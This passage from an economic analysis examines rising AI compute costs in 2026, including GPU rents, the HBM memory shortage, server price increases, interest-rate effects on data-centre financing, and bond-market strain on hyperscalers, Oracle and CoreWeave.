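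These increases don't affect all AI developers equally. The leading AI companies rent most of their outside capacity on four- or five-year contracts at fixed prices, and hyperscalers own their chips. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage because it reflects demand from smaller customers and from large ones looking for extra capacity. For the same reason, it overstates the rise in the average price of an hour of AI computing.

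### The memory shortage

Demand for computing power grew very quickly in early 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to AI agents, which use a lot of computing, and to image and video generation. AI companies' revenue was also rising fast, so they could afford to pay more. By the end of March, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Supply couldn't increase quickly, partly because HBM takes more manufacturing capacity than ordinary memory. HBM is built from dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard memory in computers and phones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026), HBM takes roughly four times as much wafer area as the same amount of conventional DRAM. If a manufacturer that produces 100 wafers of ordinary memory a month switches 20 of them to HBM, those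 20 hold only as much memory as five did before. Its total memory output falls by 15%, even though it still produces 100 wafers.

Each of Nvidia's new Rubin chips carries up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, so a rack of 72 can hold more than 20 terabytes. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM and also supply the HBM for chips from Nvidia and its rivals. As they moved production towards HBM and server memory, conventional DRAM became scarce. Its contract price rose 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts projected a further rise of 58–63% in the second, which would triple the price in six months.

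The memory shortage probably won't end soon. SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output by October 2025. Memory makers have been expanding production, but by August 2026 they still hadn't caught up with demand. Server builders were also announcing price increases for systems due in early 2027, which suggests they didn't expect memory to be cheap again by then.

Expensive memory also pushed up rents indirectly. SemiAnalysis reports that server manufacturers, worried about their margins, raised prices by much more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data-centre projects because the expected returns no longer justified the investment, which kept computing capacity off the market just as demand was growing. Others bought early to avoid further price rises, which made hardware even scarcer.

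### What a 15% price rise does

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that the companies that assemble servers for customers such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle had notified some of Nvidia's biggest customers of price increases, in many cases above 15%, for servers containing its chips. According to the report, which Fortune published as *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), the increases apply to systems shipping from early 2027, including those with Grace Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, and depend on the chip generation and the amount of memory. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Nvidia did not respond to its request for comment.

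After a 15% price rise, a dollar buys 1/1.15 as much computing as before, or about 13% less. If computing per dollar otherwise improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates for recent chip sales, the time needed to make up the loss is:

ln(1.15) ÷ ln(1.49) = 0.35 years

That is about four months. It would take a little over five months at 37% a year, the long-run rate for Nvidia's fastest chips, and nine months at the more pessimistic rate of 20%.

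The comparison is approximate because Epoch's series covers chips, while the reported increases are for whole servers. A server also contains ordinary memory, which has risen sharply in price, so the chips may have gone up by less than 15%.

A single price increase delays progress once but does not change the later growth rate. Prices would have to rise 15% every year to reduce annual growth in computing per dollar from 49% to 30%, or from 37% to 19%. The 38% rise in H100 rents was a bigger setback for anyone who had to sign a new contract, because it cancels almost ten months of progress at a growth rate of 49% a year.

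### Stalled technology or scarce supply?

Prices could be rising because chip technology is running out of improvements or because demand has grown faster than supply. In the second case, prices can fall again without any new invention.

Nvidia's profits support the second explanation. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, is about 75%, so about $25 of every $100 in sales goes on production. If two-thirds of that $25 is memory, in line with Epoch's estimate for AI chips in general, a 90% rise in memory prices adds $15 to production costs. Nvidia could absorb the increase and still have a margin of 60%. If it instead charged customers the extra $15, its price would rise by 15% and its profit in dollars would stay the same. The reported increase is therefore about what one would expect if Nvidia passed on its higher memory costs, although the figures for a given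 server will differ.

The high margin also leaves room for prices to fall. If competition reduced it to 50% while production still cost $25, the price would drop from $100 to $50 and a dollar would buy twice as much computing. That gain equals almost two years of progress at 49% a year, though it could happen only once. The memory shortage makes such a price drop less likely in the near term, because Google, Amazon and AMD need HBM from the same three suppliers as Nvidia to take its customers.

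Rents are harder to interpret. High H100 rents don't by themselves rule out a technological stall, because old chips would keep their value if new ones were hardly better. But a stall should shrink the premium for newer chips, whereas the B200's rent rose more than three times as fast as the H100's between January and October 2026. The H200 is a partial exception, since it belongs to the older generation and its rent rose the most, perhaps because it has more memory.

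Rents on contracts of different lengths provide better evidence. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre owners earn a year from each megawatt of capacity. Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Building that megawatt costs $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years. Some of the five-year contracts date from before the shortage, which exaggerates the difference, but IREN reported a similar gap between recent deals, with $22 million a year per megawatt for a five-year contract and over $40 million for a shorter one. If the customer paid $40 million in the first year of the five-year deal, the other four years would average $17.5 million. The market therefore seems to expect rents to fall a long way, though probably by less than these figures suggest, because the five-year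 customer paid about 90% of the cost of the GPUs in advance and presumably got a discount for it.

Events in November 2026 came close to a natural experiment in how supply affects the price of computing power. The US government announced that shipments of advanced chips to four countries in South-East Asia would require its permission, and that it would restrict data centres that rent such chips to Chinese companies. Asian cloud companies that had expected Chinese customers began offering their capacity to American ones. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), the rent of a B300 fell 7% within weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. More chips had become available to American customers in those weeks, while chip technology had stayed the same. The rent was still 58% higher than the $4.55 of a year earlier.

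By the end of the month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026) cited reports that SpaceX, which rents out computing to Anthropic and Google, had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Elon Musk replied that rents were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, and rising for the large, tightly connected clusters that companies use for training. His claim needs confirmation because he is selling the product. If he is right, the new supply has done little to lower rents for developers of the largest models.

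The case for a technological problem is strongest in memory. HBM uses more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary memory, and each generation of chips needs more of it, so part of the increase is a production cost that more factories won't remove. The size of that part should become clearer once memory supply catches up. If prices then fall along with the profit margins of Nvidia and the memory makers, scarcity was the main cause. If margins shrink but prices stay high, production has become more expensive, and computing per dollar is unlikely to keep improving 1.4x a year. Comparing the production cost per unit of computing for Rubin and Blackwell chips would be a more direct test, since that cost doesn't depend on how much customers are willing to pay.

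## How does a higher interest rate change the cost of AI computing?

A higher cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require, makes computing more expensive even if Nvidia doesn't change its prices. This direct effect is small for chips because they wear out or become outdated quickly. Higher rates can hurt AI developers more by making investors less willing to fund them. But rates may also rise because investors expect AI to succeed, so an increase is not necessarily bad for AI.

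### From purchase price to yearly cost

Suppose a machine costs P, lasts n years and earns the same amount, A, at the end of each year. Its investors require a yearly return of r. A dollar that arrives in k years is worth only 1/(1+r)^k today, because that smaller sum, invested now at r, would grow to a dollar by then. The machine pays for itself if its earnings, valued this way, add up to its price:

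P = A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)^2 + … + A/(1+r)^n

Summing the series and solving for A gives the annuity formula, which banks also use to calculate mortgage payments:

A = P·r / (1 − (1+r)^−n)

For example, a $100 machine that lasts two years has to earn $53.78 a year if r is 5%. After one year the investors are owed $105. The first payment reduces this to $51.22, which grows to $53.78 by the end of the second year, and the second payment pays it off.

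### A one-gigawatt data centre

Suppose a data centre has one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. The equipment costs $34 billion and lasts 5 years, while the buildings, cooling and power equipment cost $16 billion and last 20. These figures are illustrative but realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, almost the same split. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a similar total from a company that builds the servers.

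| | Price | Life | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 7% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $34bn | 5 years | $7.85bn | $8.29bn | 5.6% |
| Buildings and power equipment | $16bn | 20 years | $1.28bn | $1.51bn | 17.6% |
| Total | $50bn | | $9.14bn | $9.80bn | 7.3% |

A large rise in the cost of capital, of two percentage points, increases the data centre's annual cost by about 7% before electricity. If the electricity bill is included, which Foxconn puts at $1.3 billion, the increase is about 6.4%.

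Equipment costs are less sensitive to interest rates than building costs because most of the yearly cost of equipment is repayment of the purchase price. At a 5% rate, every $100 of equipment costs $23.10 a year, of which $20 pays back the price over five years and about $3 is the investors' return. Every $100 of buildings costs $8.02 a year, of which $5 pays back the price. Raising the rate to 7% adds $1.29 to the yearly cost of the equipment, an increase of about 6%, and $1.42 to that of the buildings, an increase of about 18%. For a power plant that lasts 40 years, the same change raises the yearly cost by 29%. Higher rates therefore discourage investment in electricity supply more than investment in chips.

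Chip progress would soon make up for the extra cost. Offsetting the additional $0.67 billion a year requires the equipment for a given amount of computing to become about 8% cheaper. This takes three months if price-performance improves 1.4x a year, as *Slowdown After 2028* assumes, and two and a half months at Epoch's recent rate of 49% a year. Even at 1.2x a year, it takes less than six months.

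The 15% price increase that server makers announced in August 2026 matters more. If it applied to all the computing equipment, it would raise this data centre's yearly cost by 13%, as much as a rise in the cost of capital from 5% to about 8.5%.

### How fast a chip loses its value

The annuity formula assumes that a chip earns the same amount every year and then suddenly becomes worthless. In reality it loses value gradually as better chips come out. Economists account for this with the user cost of capital, the cost of owning an asset for one year:

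User cost = P × (r + δ)

Here δ is the fraction of a chip's value that the owner expects to lose over the year. Someone who borrows P at interest rate r to buy a chip owes P(1+r) a year later and can sell the chip for P(1−δ). To break even, the chip has to earn the difference, which is P(r + δ).

If new chips offer 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, a one-year-old chip should sell for about 1/1.4 of its original price, a loss of 29%. Adding interest gives a user cost of 34% of the price at an interest rate of 5% and 36% at 7%. This 6% increase is close to the result from the annuity formula. If chip progress slows to 1.2 times a year, the expected loss falls to 17%, and the same change in interest rates raises the user cost by 9%. Interest rates therefore matter more when chips improve more slowly. Slower progress also makes chips cheaper to own because they keep their value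 longer, which partly compensates developers for the lack of better ones.

The equipment's lifespan affects the cost much more than a percentage point or two of interest. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. In the simpler example above, shortening the equipment's life from five years to four would raise the total by 19%, well over twice the effect of the higher rate.

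A company's cost of capital also differs from the rate set by a central bank. It is an average of the returns that lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much each provides. If a company raises half its money from loans at 5% and half from shareholders who want 9%, its cost of capital is 7%. If the loan rate then rises by two percentage points and shareholders still want 9%, the average rises by only one point.

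### What this calculation leaves out

So far the calculation covers a company that can raise as much money as it wants and already knows what its chips will earn. But many AI companies are spending now in the hope of large profits much later, and higher rates reduce what those profits are worth today. A billion dollars expected in ten years is worth $614 million at 5% and $508 million at 7%, a fall of 17%. The fall is 31% for profits expected in twenty years and 2% for profits expected next year. Higher rates are therefore a small concern for a data-centre owner with a signed five-year contract and a larger one for a developer paying for research that might bring in money in the late 2030s. R&D compute is thus probably more exposed to interest rates than the compute that serves today's customers.

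Share prices fall for the same reason. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin says that the average payment to shareholders is perhaps 10 or 20 years away. This implies that a lasting one-percentage-point rise in the return shareholders require would lower share prices by very roughly 10–20% if expected profits stayed the same. A young AI company that sells shares to buy chips would then have to sell a larger stake in itself to buy the same number.

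Some borrowers can't get a loan at any interest rate. Suppose a lender charges a neocloud 10% and sees a 5% chance of losing everything. It expects to get back $1.045 for each dollar lent. If it charges 15%, the higher payments might raise the chance of failure to 12%, and it would expect only $1.012. The higher rate makes the loan worse for the lender, so beyond some point it will refuse to lend. The data centre then doesn't get built, and there is no interest rate to put in the annuity formula.

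Fixed-rate debt delays the effect of higher rates, because a company pays the old rate until its loan falls due and has to be replaced. If it then refinances $10 billion at 10% instead of 8%, it pays an extra $200 million a year for chips it already owns. A company that finances a 20-year building with five-year loans has to refinance three times. If it can't find a new lender, it may have to sell the data centre or go bankrupt, although the chips would probably keep working for a new owner. A credit crisis could therefore stop the world's stock of computing from growing without reducing it much.

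Companies that pay out of their own profits are better protected from higher rates. Their money still has a cost, because they could have earned interest on it or returned it to shareholders, but they don't need a lender to approve them. This protection is weakening for the largest buyers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of the hyperscalers, including Oracle, was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

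### How much businesses respond

Economists have long expected interest rates to affect investment strongly, but the evidence is mixed. In *Do CFOs Think Investment is Sensitive to Interest Rates?*, US Federal Reserve economists Sharpe and Suarez (2013) report that most of the chief financial officers they asked expected to change their investment plans little. Only 8% of firms would invest more if their borrowing costs fell by one percentage point, and another 8% if they fell by up to two. The response to increases was somewhat stronger, with 16% cutting investment after a one-point rise and another 15% after a rise of between one and two points. About two-thirds of firms would therefore not react to the two-point increase in the data-centre example.

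*Why Isn't Business Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (Sharpe and Suarez, 2021) found that firms most often attributed their insensitivity to interest rates to having plenty of cash. That fits hyperscalers up to about 2025 but not neoclouds. The surveys also asked about intentions during an economic recovery, when interest rates were low, and managers may be wrong about how they would behave if financing became scarce.

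Investment seems to depend more on demand than on interest rates. Mason (2023), in *At Barron's*, argues that businesses pay little attention to interest rates while their sales are growing, and that their spending supports other companies' sales. On this view, investment is steady for long periods but can stall abruptly once demand weakens. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, took a similar view of AI in October 2025, saying he didn't think data-centre spending was "especially interest-sensitive" because it rested on long-run expectations (Fortune, 2025).

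AI spending has also grown so quickly that a modest response to higher interest rates would be hard to see. Suppose the 7% increase in yearly cost led companies to order 7% less computing. If orders otherwise grew 2.5x a year, they would return to their old level within a month. To delay AI computing by much more than that, higher interest rates would have to slow the growth in orders. A loss of confidence among shareholders or lenders could do that, but a slightly higher yearly cost probably couldn't.

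### Why success would raise interest rates

Expectations about AI also affect interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, rise when people expect AI to make them much richer. These people have less reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future income. Savings become scarcer, so lenders can charge more. Real rates also rise if people think AI might cause human extinction, since savings would then be useless.

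The simplest version, known as the Ramsey rule, fits in one line:

r = ρ + p + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly probability of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, ρ is 1% and p is zero, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% implies 31%. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines AI that transforms the economy for the better as AI that brings 30% growth.

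In past data from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real interest rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap, so the data contain fewer independent cases than they seem to, but surveys of forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. The relationship reverses in the short run, when interest rates that are too high slow the economy.

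In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was decades away or financial markets were badly mistaken. In March 2026, Halperin still thought markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon. The 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in more than 20 years but far below what 30% growth would imply. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether markets expected growth of 5% or 2–3%, so rates are a poor guide to less extreme outcomes, such as a long, gradual rise.

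Interest rates could also rise because companies building expensive data centres compete with everyone else for the available savings. This mechanism doesn't depend on how households plan for the future. The economist Tyler Cowen expects real rates to rise for this reason, and because AI will make capital more productive. He thinks human-level AI could raise investment by 5% of US output or more. He expects rates would then stay high for several decades, until the wealth created by AI replenished the supply of savings, though he calls all this more of a guess than a prediction.

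Demand of this kind is already visible. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites projections that five companies' capital spending will rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027. One of the bank's economists compares this to total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion. So far, weaker housing construction has offset much of the increase, and private investment as a share of the economy has been roughly flat since 2018. AI can also affect rates through inflation, because central banks usually raise rates when inflation persists. In March 2026 Powell said that building data centres was pushing up the prices of the goods and services that go into them (Fortune, 2026).

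### Reasons to doubt the link

Growth may not make people save less if it brings new and better things to buy. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that televisions became better as well as cheaper. If AI leads to goods nobody can buy today, such as new medical treatments, a dollar might be worth more in the future. People would then save more, and interest rates would fall.

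The effect of AI on interest rates also depends on who gets rich from it. Caleb Maresca (2025) first found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough, but his later model gave the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return that shareholders require over the risk-free rate, rises from 6% to more than 20%. If he is right, government bond yields could fall while AI companies' cost of capital rose, because those companies rely on investors who require a premium for taking risk.

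Households may not behave as the models assume either. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed told Horwich that few people connect a richer economy with becoming richer themselves. But people who own shares have gained from the AI boom and are spending some of those gains. McKay estimates that this adds 0.5% to 1% of US output to consumption each year, which also puts upward pressure on rates.

Bond markets have so far provided little support for the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. With γ set to 2, the Ramsey rule would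 imply that the average release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points. The paper lists other explanations for the lower yields. For instance, AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

The pattern of yields falling around AI releases is fragile. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculated that an earlier version of the result implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone lowered yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, which is implausibly large when yields averaged about 4.25%. When he added open models, which anyone can download, the overall effect was close to zero. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around 24 closed releases and rose by about as much around 23 open ones. He also found no meaningful difference between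 releases that moved forecasts of general AI earlier and those that moved them later.

Estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up the changes in four such estimates during three-day windows around different kinds of news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for only about a fifth of the increase, and central bank meetings accounted for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

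This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because investors can change their minds about AI between releases, and the borrowing for data centres happens over months, outside these windows. Policymakers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, and he expects AI to push it up further. Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as chair, thinks AI will lower costs so much that the central bank can keep rates low without causing inflation.

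### When a higher rate is a brake

The same increase in interest rates can accompany a fall or a rise in AI investment, depending on why rates rose. Suppose investors expect the one-gigawatt data centre to earn $11 billion a year before capital costs. At an interest rate of 5%, they have $1.9 billion left after those costs. If more government borrowing raises the rate to 7%, they have $1.2 billion left, and developers will cancel some of their less promising projects. But suppose the rate rises to 7% because AI companies now expect $13 billion a year from each data centre and are all trying to borrow at once. The surplus then grows to $3.2 billion, and the companies build more.

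The higher rate still holds back investment in the second case, since the surplus would have been $3.9 billion at 5%. It also hurts other borrowers, such as housebuilders, who pay more interest without sharing in the AI boom. But a higher rate alone does not show that AI investment is slowing.

Comparing interest rates with AI spending gives only partial evidence of how rates affect spending. If both rise together, strong demand for AI is a natural explanation, but government borrowing could be raising rates while optimism about AI separately raises spending. A rate increase unrelated to AI, such as an unexpected decision by a central bank, would provide better evidence. If companies that depend on loans then cut their chip orders while cash-rich companies kept theirs, higher borrowing costs would be the likely cause.

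## Have higher interest rates slowed AI investment?

Interest rates in the United States rose steeply in 2022–2023 and again in 2026. The largest AI investors kept building through both periods, apart from a small dip in 2023. In 2026 the more indebted companies have had either to pay much more to borrow or to find money elsewhere, but there is little sign so far that they are building less. It may be too early to see an effect.

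### Andrew Ng's prediction

In 2022 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also runs a venture studio, wrote two open letters about what rising interest rates would mean for AI. In the first, *What Rising Interest Rates Mean for AI, Part 1*, he predicted that investors would value cash today more highly relative to profits many years away. Speculative technology such as self-driving cars would then struggle to find funding, and AI teams would face pressure to show results quickly. A team asking for $300,000 a year would do better by showing that its system would save $1 million within two years. Ng expected some overhyped projects to disappear, but thought society would lose more than it gained.

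Andrew Ng's *What Rising Interest Rates Mean for AI, Part 2* (2022) argued that investors should fund long-term AI despite rising interest rates. Inflation was so high that real interest rates for periods of up to five years were negative. Ng also thought the possible returns on AI were large enough to make a few percentage points of interest unimportant, and gave the example of a project with a 150% return. If such a project turned $100 into $250 after five years, the $250 would be worth $196 today at an interest rate of 5%, almost twice the outlay.

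This works only if the 150% is an average that includes the failures. If the project has a 50% chance of paying $250 and a 50% chance of paying nothing, its expected payoff is $125. That is more than the $100 outlay when interest rates are zero, but at 5% it is worth only $98 today. Higher rates can therefore rule out a risky project even when success would bring a large payoff.

Ng added that inflation is a reason to buy early. If a $100 GPU will cost $120 next year, it makes sense to buy it now even at 10% interest. Computing usually gets cheaper, so buyers gain by waiting. But in 2026 server makers were announcing price rises of 15% and more, which made this point more relevant than when Ng wrote it.

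### What happened in 2022–2023

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, and kept it there until September 2024. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England also raised their rates steeply. Worldwide funding for start-ups fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, much as Ng had predicted. But start-ups had raised exceptional amounts in 2021, so funding would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

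The largest companies reacted less. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* shows figures that the asset manager Vanguard compiled for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

| Year | Capex | Growth | Bonds sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97bn | | $50bn |
| 2021 | $131bn | 35% | $42bn |
| 2022 | $159bn | 21% | $48bn |
| 2023 | $154bn | −3% | $17bn |
| 2024 | $241bn | 56% | $20bn |
| 2025 | $416bn | 73% | $93bn |
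| 2026 | $777bn (forecast) | 87% | $132bn (to July) |
| 2027 | $1,080bn (forecast) | 39% | |

The 3% fall in 2023 is consistent with higher rates discouraging investment, but these totals include Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon was cutting back on those after expanding too fast during the pandemic. The five companies sold 64% fewer bonds in 2023 than in 2022, so they may well have been avoiding expensive debt. They could do this without giving up many projects because their profits covered most of what they wanted to build.

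The hyperscalers' capex grew 56% in 2024, although the Federal Reserve kept its rate at the peak for most of the year. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the expected returns on AI computing rose far more than the cost of capital. Ng's second letter was the better guide for companies with plenty of cash. The episode is less informative about companies that have to borrow, which by 2026 included most of the hyperscalers.

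### The rise in yields in 2026

Lenders use the yield on 10-year US government bonds (Treasuries) as a reference for many other loans. The yield was about 4.6% in mid-July 2026 and later peaked at 5.36%, according to Bloomberg's *Big Banks See Treasury Rebound in 2027 as Fed Concludes Hikes* (2026). The Federal Reserve began raising its own rate in September. In October, The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) described yields above 5.3% as the highest since 2002.

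Yields have since fallen a little. The official 10-year Treasury yield was 5.06% in early December (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs*, 2026), about one percentage point higher than a year earlier. On 3 December the 2-year yield was 4.85% and the 30-year yield was 5.40% (More, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*, 2026).

AI companies pay a spread on top of these yields. Mint (2026) reported in August that hyperscalers' bonds maturing in 2035 yielded 5.7% on average, up from 4.75% a year before. Their spread over Treasuries had widened from 0.44 to 1.05 percentage points. About two-thirds of the increase in the bonds' yield therefore came from lenders wanting more compensation for lending to these companies, and a third from the general rise in Treasury yields.

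An increase in the interest rate from 4.75% to 5.7% raises the yearly cost of the $50 billion, one-gigawatt data centre priced in the previous section by about 3.4%. A hyperscaler that expects a good profit from the data centre has little reason to cancel it over an increase of that size.

### Bond sales rose along with yields

Companies normally postpone bond sales when borrowing becomes more expensive. *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* (Vossos, 2026) cites Bloomberg data showing that, in the ten years to 2025, sales of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, tended to fall when yields rose. Postponing sales helps to stabilise the market because companies issue fewer new bonds when investors are reluctant to buy them.

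By early October 2026, companies had sold $1.69 trillion of US corporate bonds, about $390 billion (30%) more than in the same period of 2025, even though average yields had climbed 1.2 percentage points to 5.97%. AI accounts for a large part of the increase. According to Bank of America figures cited by Mint, AI-related investment-grade debt reached $309 billion by August, $173 billion more than the $136 billion for the whole of 2025. The comparison is rough because the figures for total sales and AI-related debt cover different periods and probably different sets of bonds. Companies were also borrowing to pay for takeovers.

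Hans Mikkelsen, a credit strategist at TD Securities, described the new borrowing as "price-insensitive". Strategists at the hedge fund Sona estimated that if spreads widened by 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points, hyperscalers would mainly respond by borrowing for shorter periods.

Higher yields seem to have reduced borrowing by companies outside AI more than by AI companies. In one week of October, US companies sold $11.4 billion of bonds, less than half of what dealers had expected, and a banker at MUFG said "sticker shock" was holding up deals.

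### Alphabet and CoreWeave don't pay the same rate

Yields differ greatly between borrowers, which the average does not show. *Oracle Anleihe* (2026), from the German stock-market site Aktiencheck, gives the median change in the spreads of 110 bonds over the three months to early December.

| Borrowers | Increase in spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | 0.18 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
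| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (four unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |

Prices of credit default swaps (CDS), which pay out if a borrower fails to repay its debt, show the same divide. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost $43,000 a year in August 2025 and $213,000 in August 2026, while the same cover for Alphabet's debt cost $56,000. By 30 November Oracle's figure had reached a record $371,000, or 3.71% of the amount insured, compared with about 2% during the 2008 financial crisis.

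The 3.71% premium would cover the expected loss if the chance of default were roughly 6% a year. This calculation uses the common assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default and lose the other 60% (3.71 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6). Sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk, so they probably think the chance of default is lower.

Oracle told investors in June that it would take on no more debt in 2026, but in November it sold $10 billion of bonds at interest rates of 7% to 8.65% and raised about the same amount by selling shares, according to *Oracle Anleihen* (2026). S&P had already lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the bottom step of investment grade. The agency expected Oracle to fall almost $42 billion short of covering its spending in the financial year to May 2027. One more downgrade by S&P would give Oracle a high-yield rating, and many funds can hold only limited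 amounts of high-yield debt.

That November sale also used up all the new financing Oracle had told investors it would raise until fiscal 2030, according to another Aktiencheck article, *Oracle Anleihen*. If Oracle keeps to this limit, it will have to pay for further growth with its own cash or its customers' money. However, it kept the promise it made in June for only about five months.

CoreWeave, a neocloud, is in a harder position, with about $47 billion of debt at the end of September. In the third quarter, its net interest expense was $846 million and its operating income was $207 million (CoreWeave, 2026). Its unsecured bonds, which have no specific assets behind them, yielded about 17.5% in early December. The one-gigawatt data centre would cost $13.7 billion a year if financed entirely at that rate, compared with $9.4 billion at the hyperscalers' 5.7%. Chips would have to improve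 for more than a year at their recent pace to offset the difference.

CoreWeave avoids paying 17.5% interest on most of its funding by borrowing against signed customer contracts. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's finance chief ruled out more unsecured debt for the parent company through 2027 at current yields. The company expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should cover most of its 2027 spending.

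CoreWeave raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending plan from $35 billion to $37 billion and left the upper end at $39 billion, according to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). The company said it was installing equipment sooner than planned. So far, expensive debt has changed where CoreWeave gets its money, and its customers and suppliers are taking on more of the cost of financing its chips.

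### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

The four largest spenders hardly changed their plans between July and October, while yields climbed. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles their forecasts from earnings reports. The table adds three companies that depend more on outside money. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in July | Latest 2026 plan | 2027 |
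|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | "Meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | To "increase significantly" |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 | |
| These four | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 | 1,040 (analysts' consensus) |
| Oracle | | | 90–95 (year to May 2027) | |
| CoreWeave | | | 37–39 | |
| SpaceX | | | 88 | 278 |

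Only Microsoft made a cut. It cut $5 billion and blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The 2027 consensus implies growth of about 42% and comes from the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). SpaceX's figures are from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

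However, the four companies are running out of spare cash. In the third quarter, free cash flow, the money left from a company's operations after capex, was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta. Only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow had fallen from $209 billion to $62 billion over twelve months.

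Shareholders objected, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing these results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell 13%, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that in Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. Shareholders' objections matter more to companies that plan to sell shares, such as Alphabet, which hopes to raise $85 billion that way.

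Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the race in AI capital spending may peak in 2026, or at least pause, and that credit markets could be the cause. The companies' plans still point to a large increase in 2027.

### Has expensive borrowing stopped any data centres?

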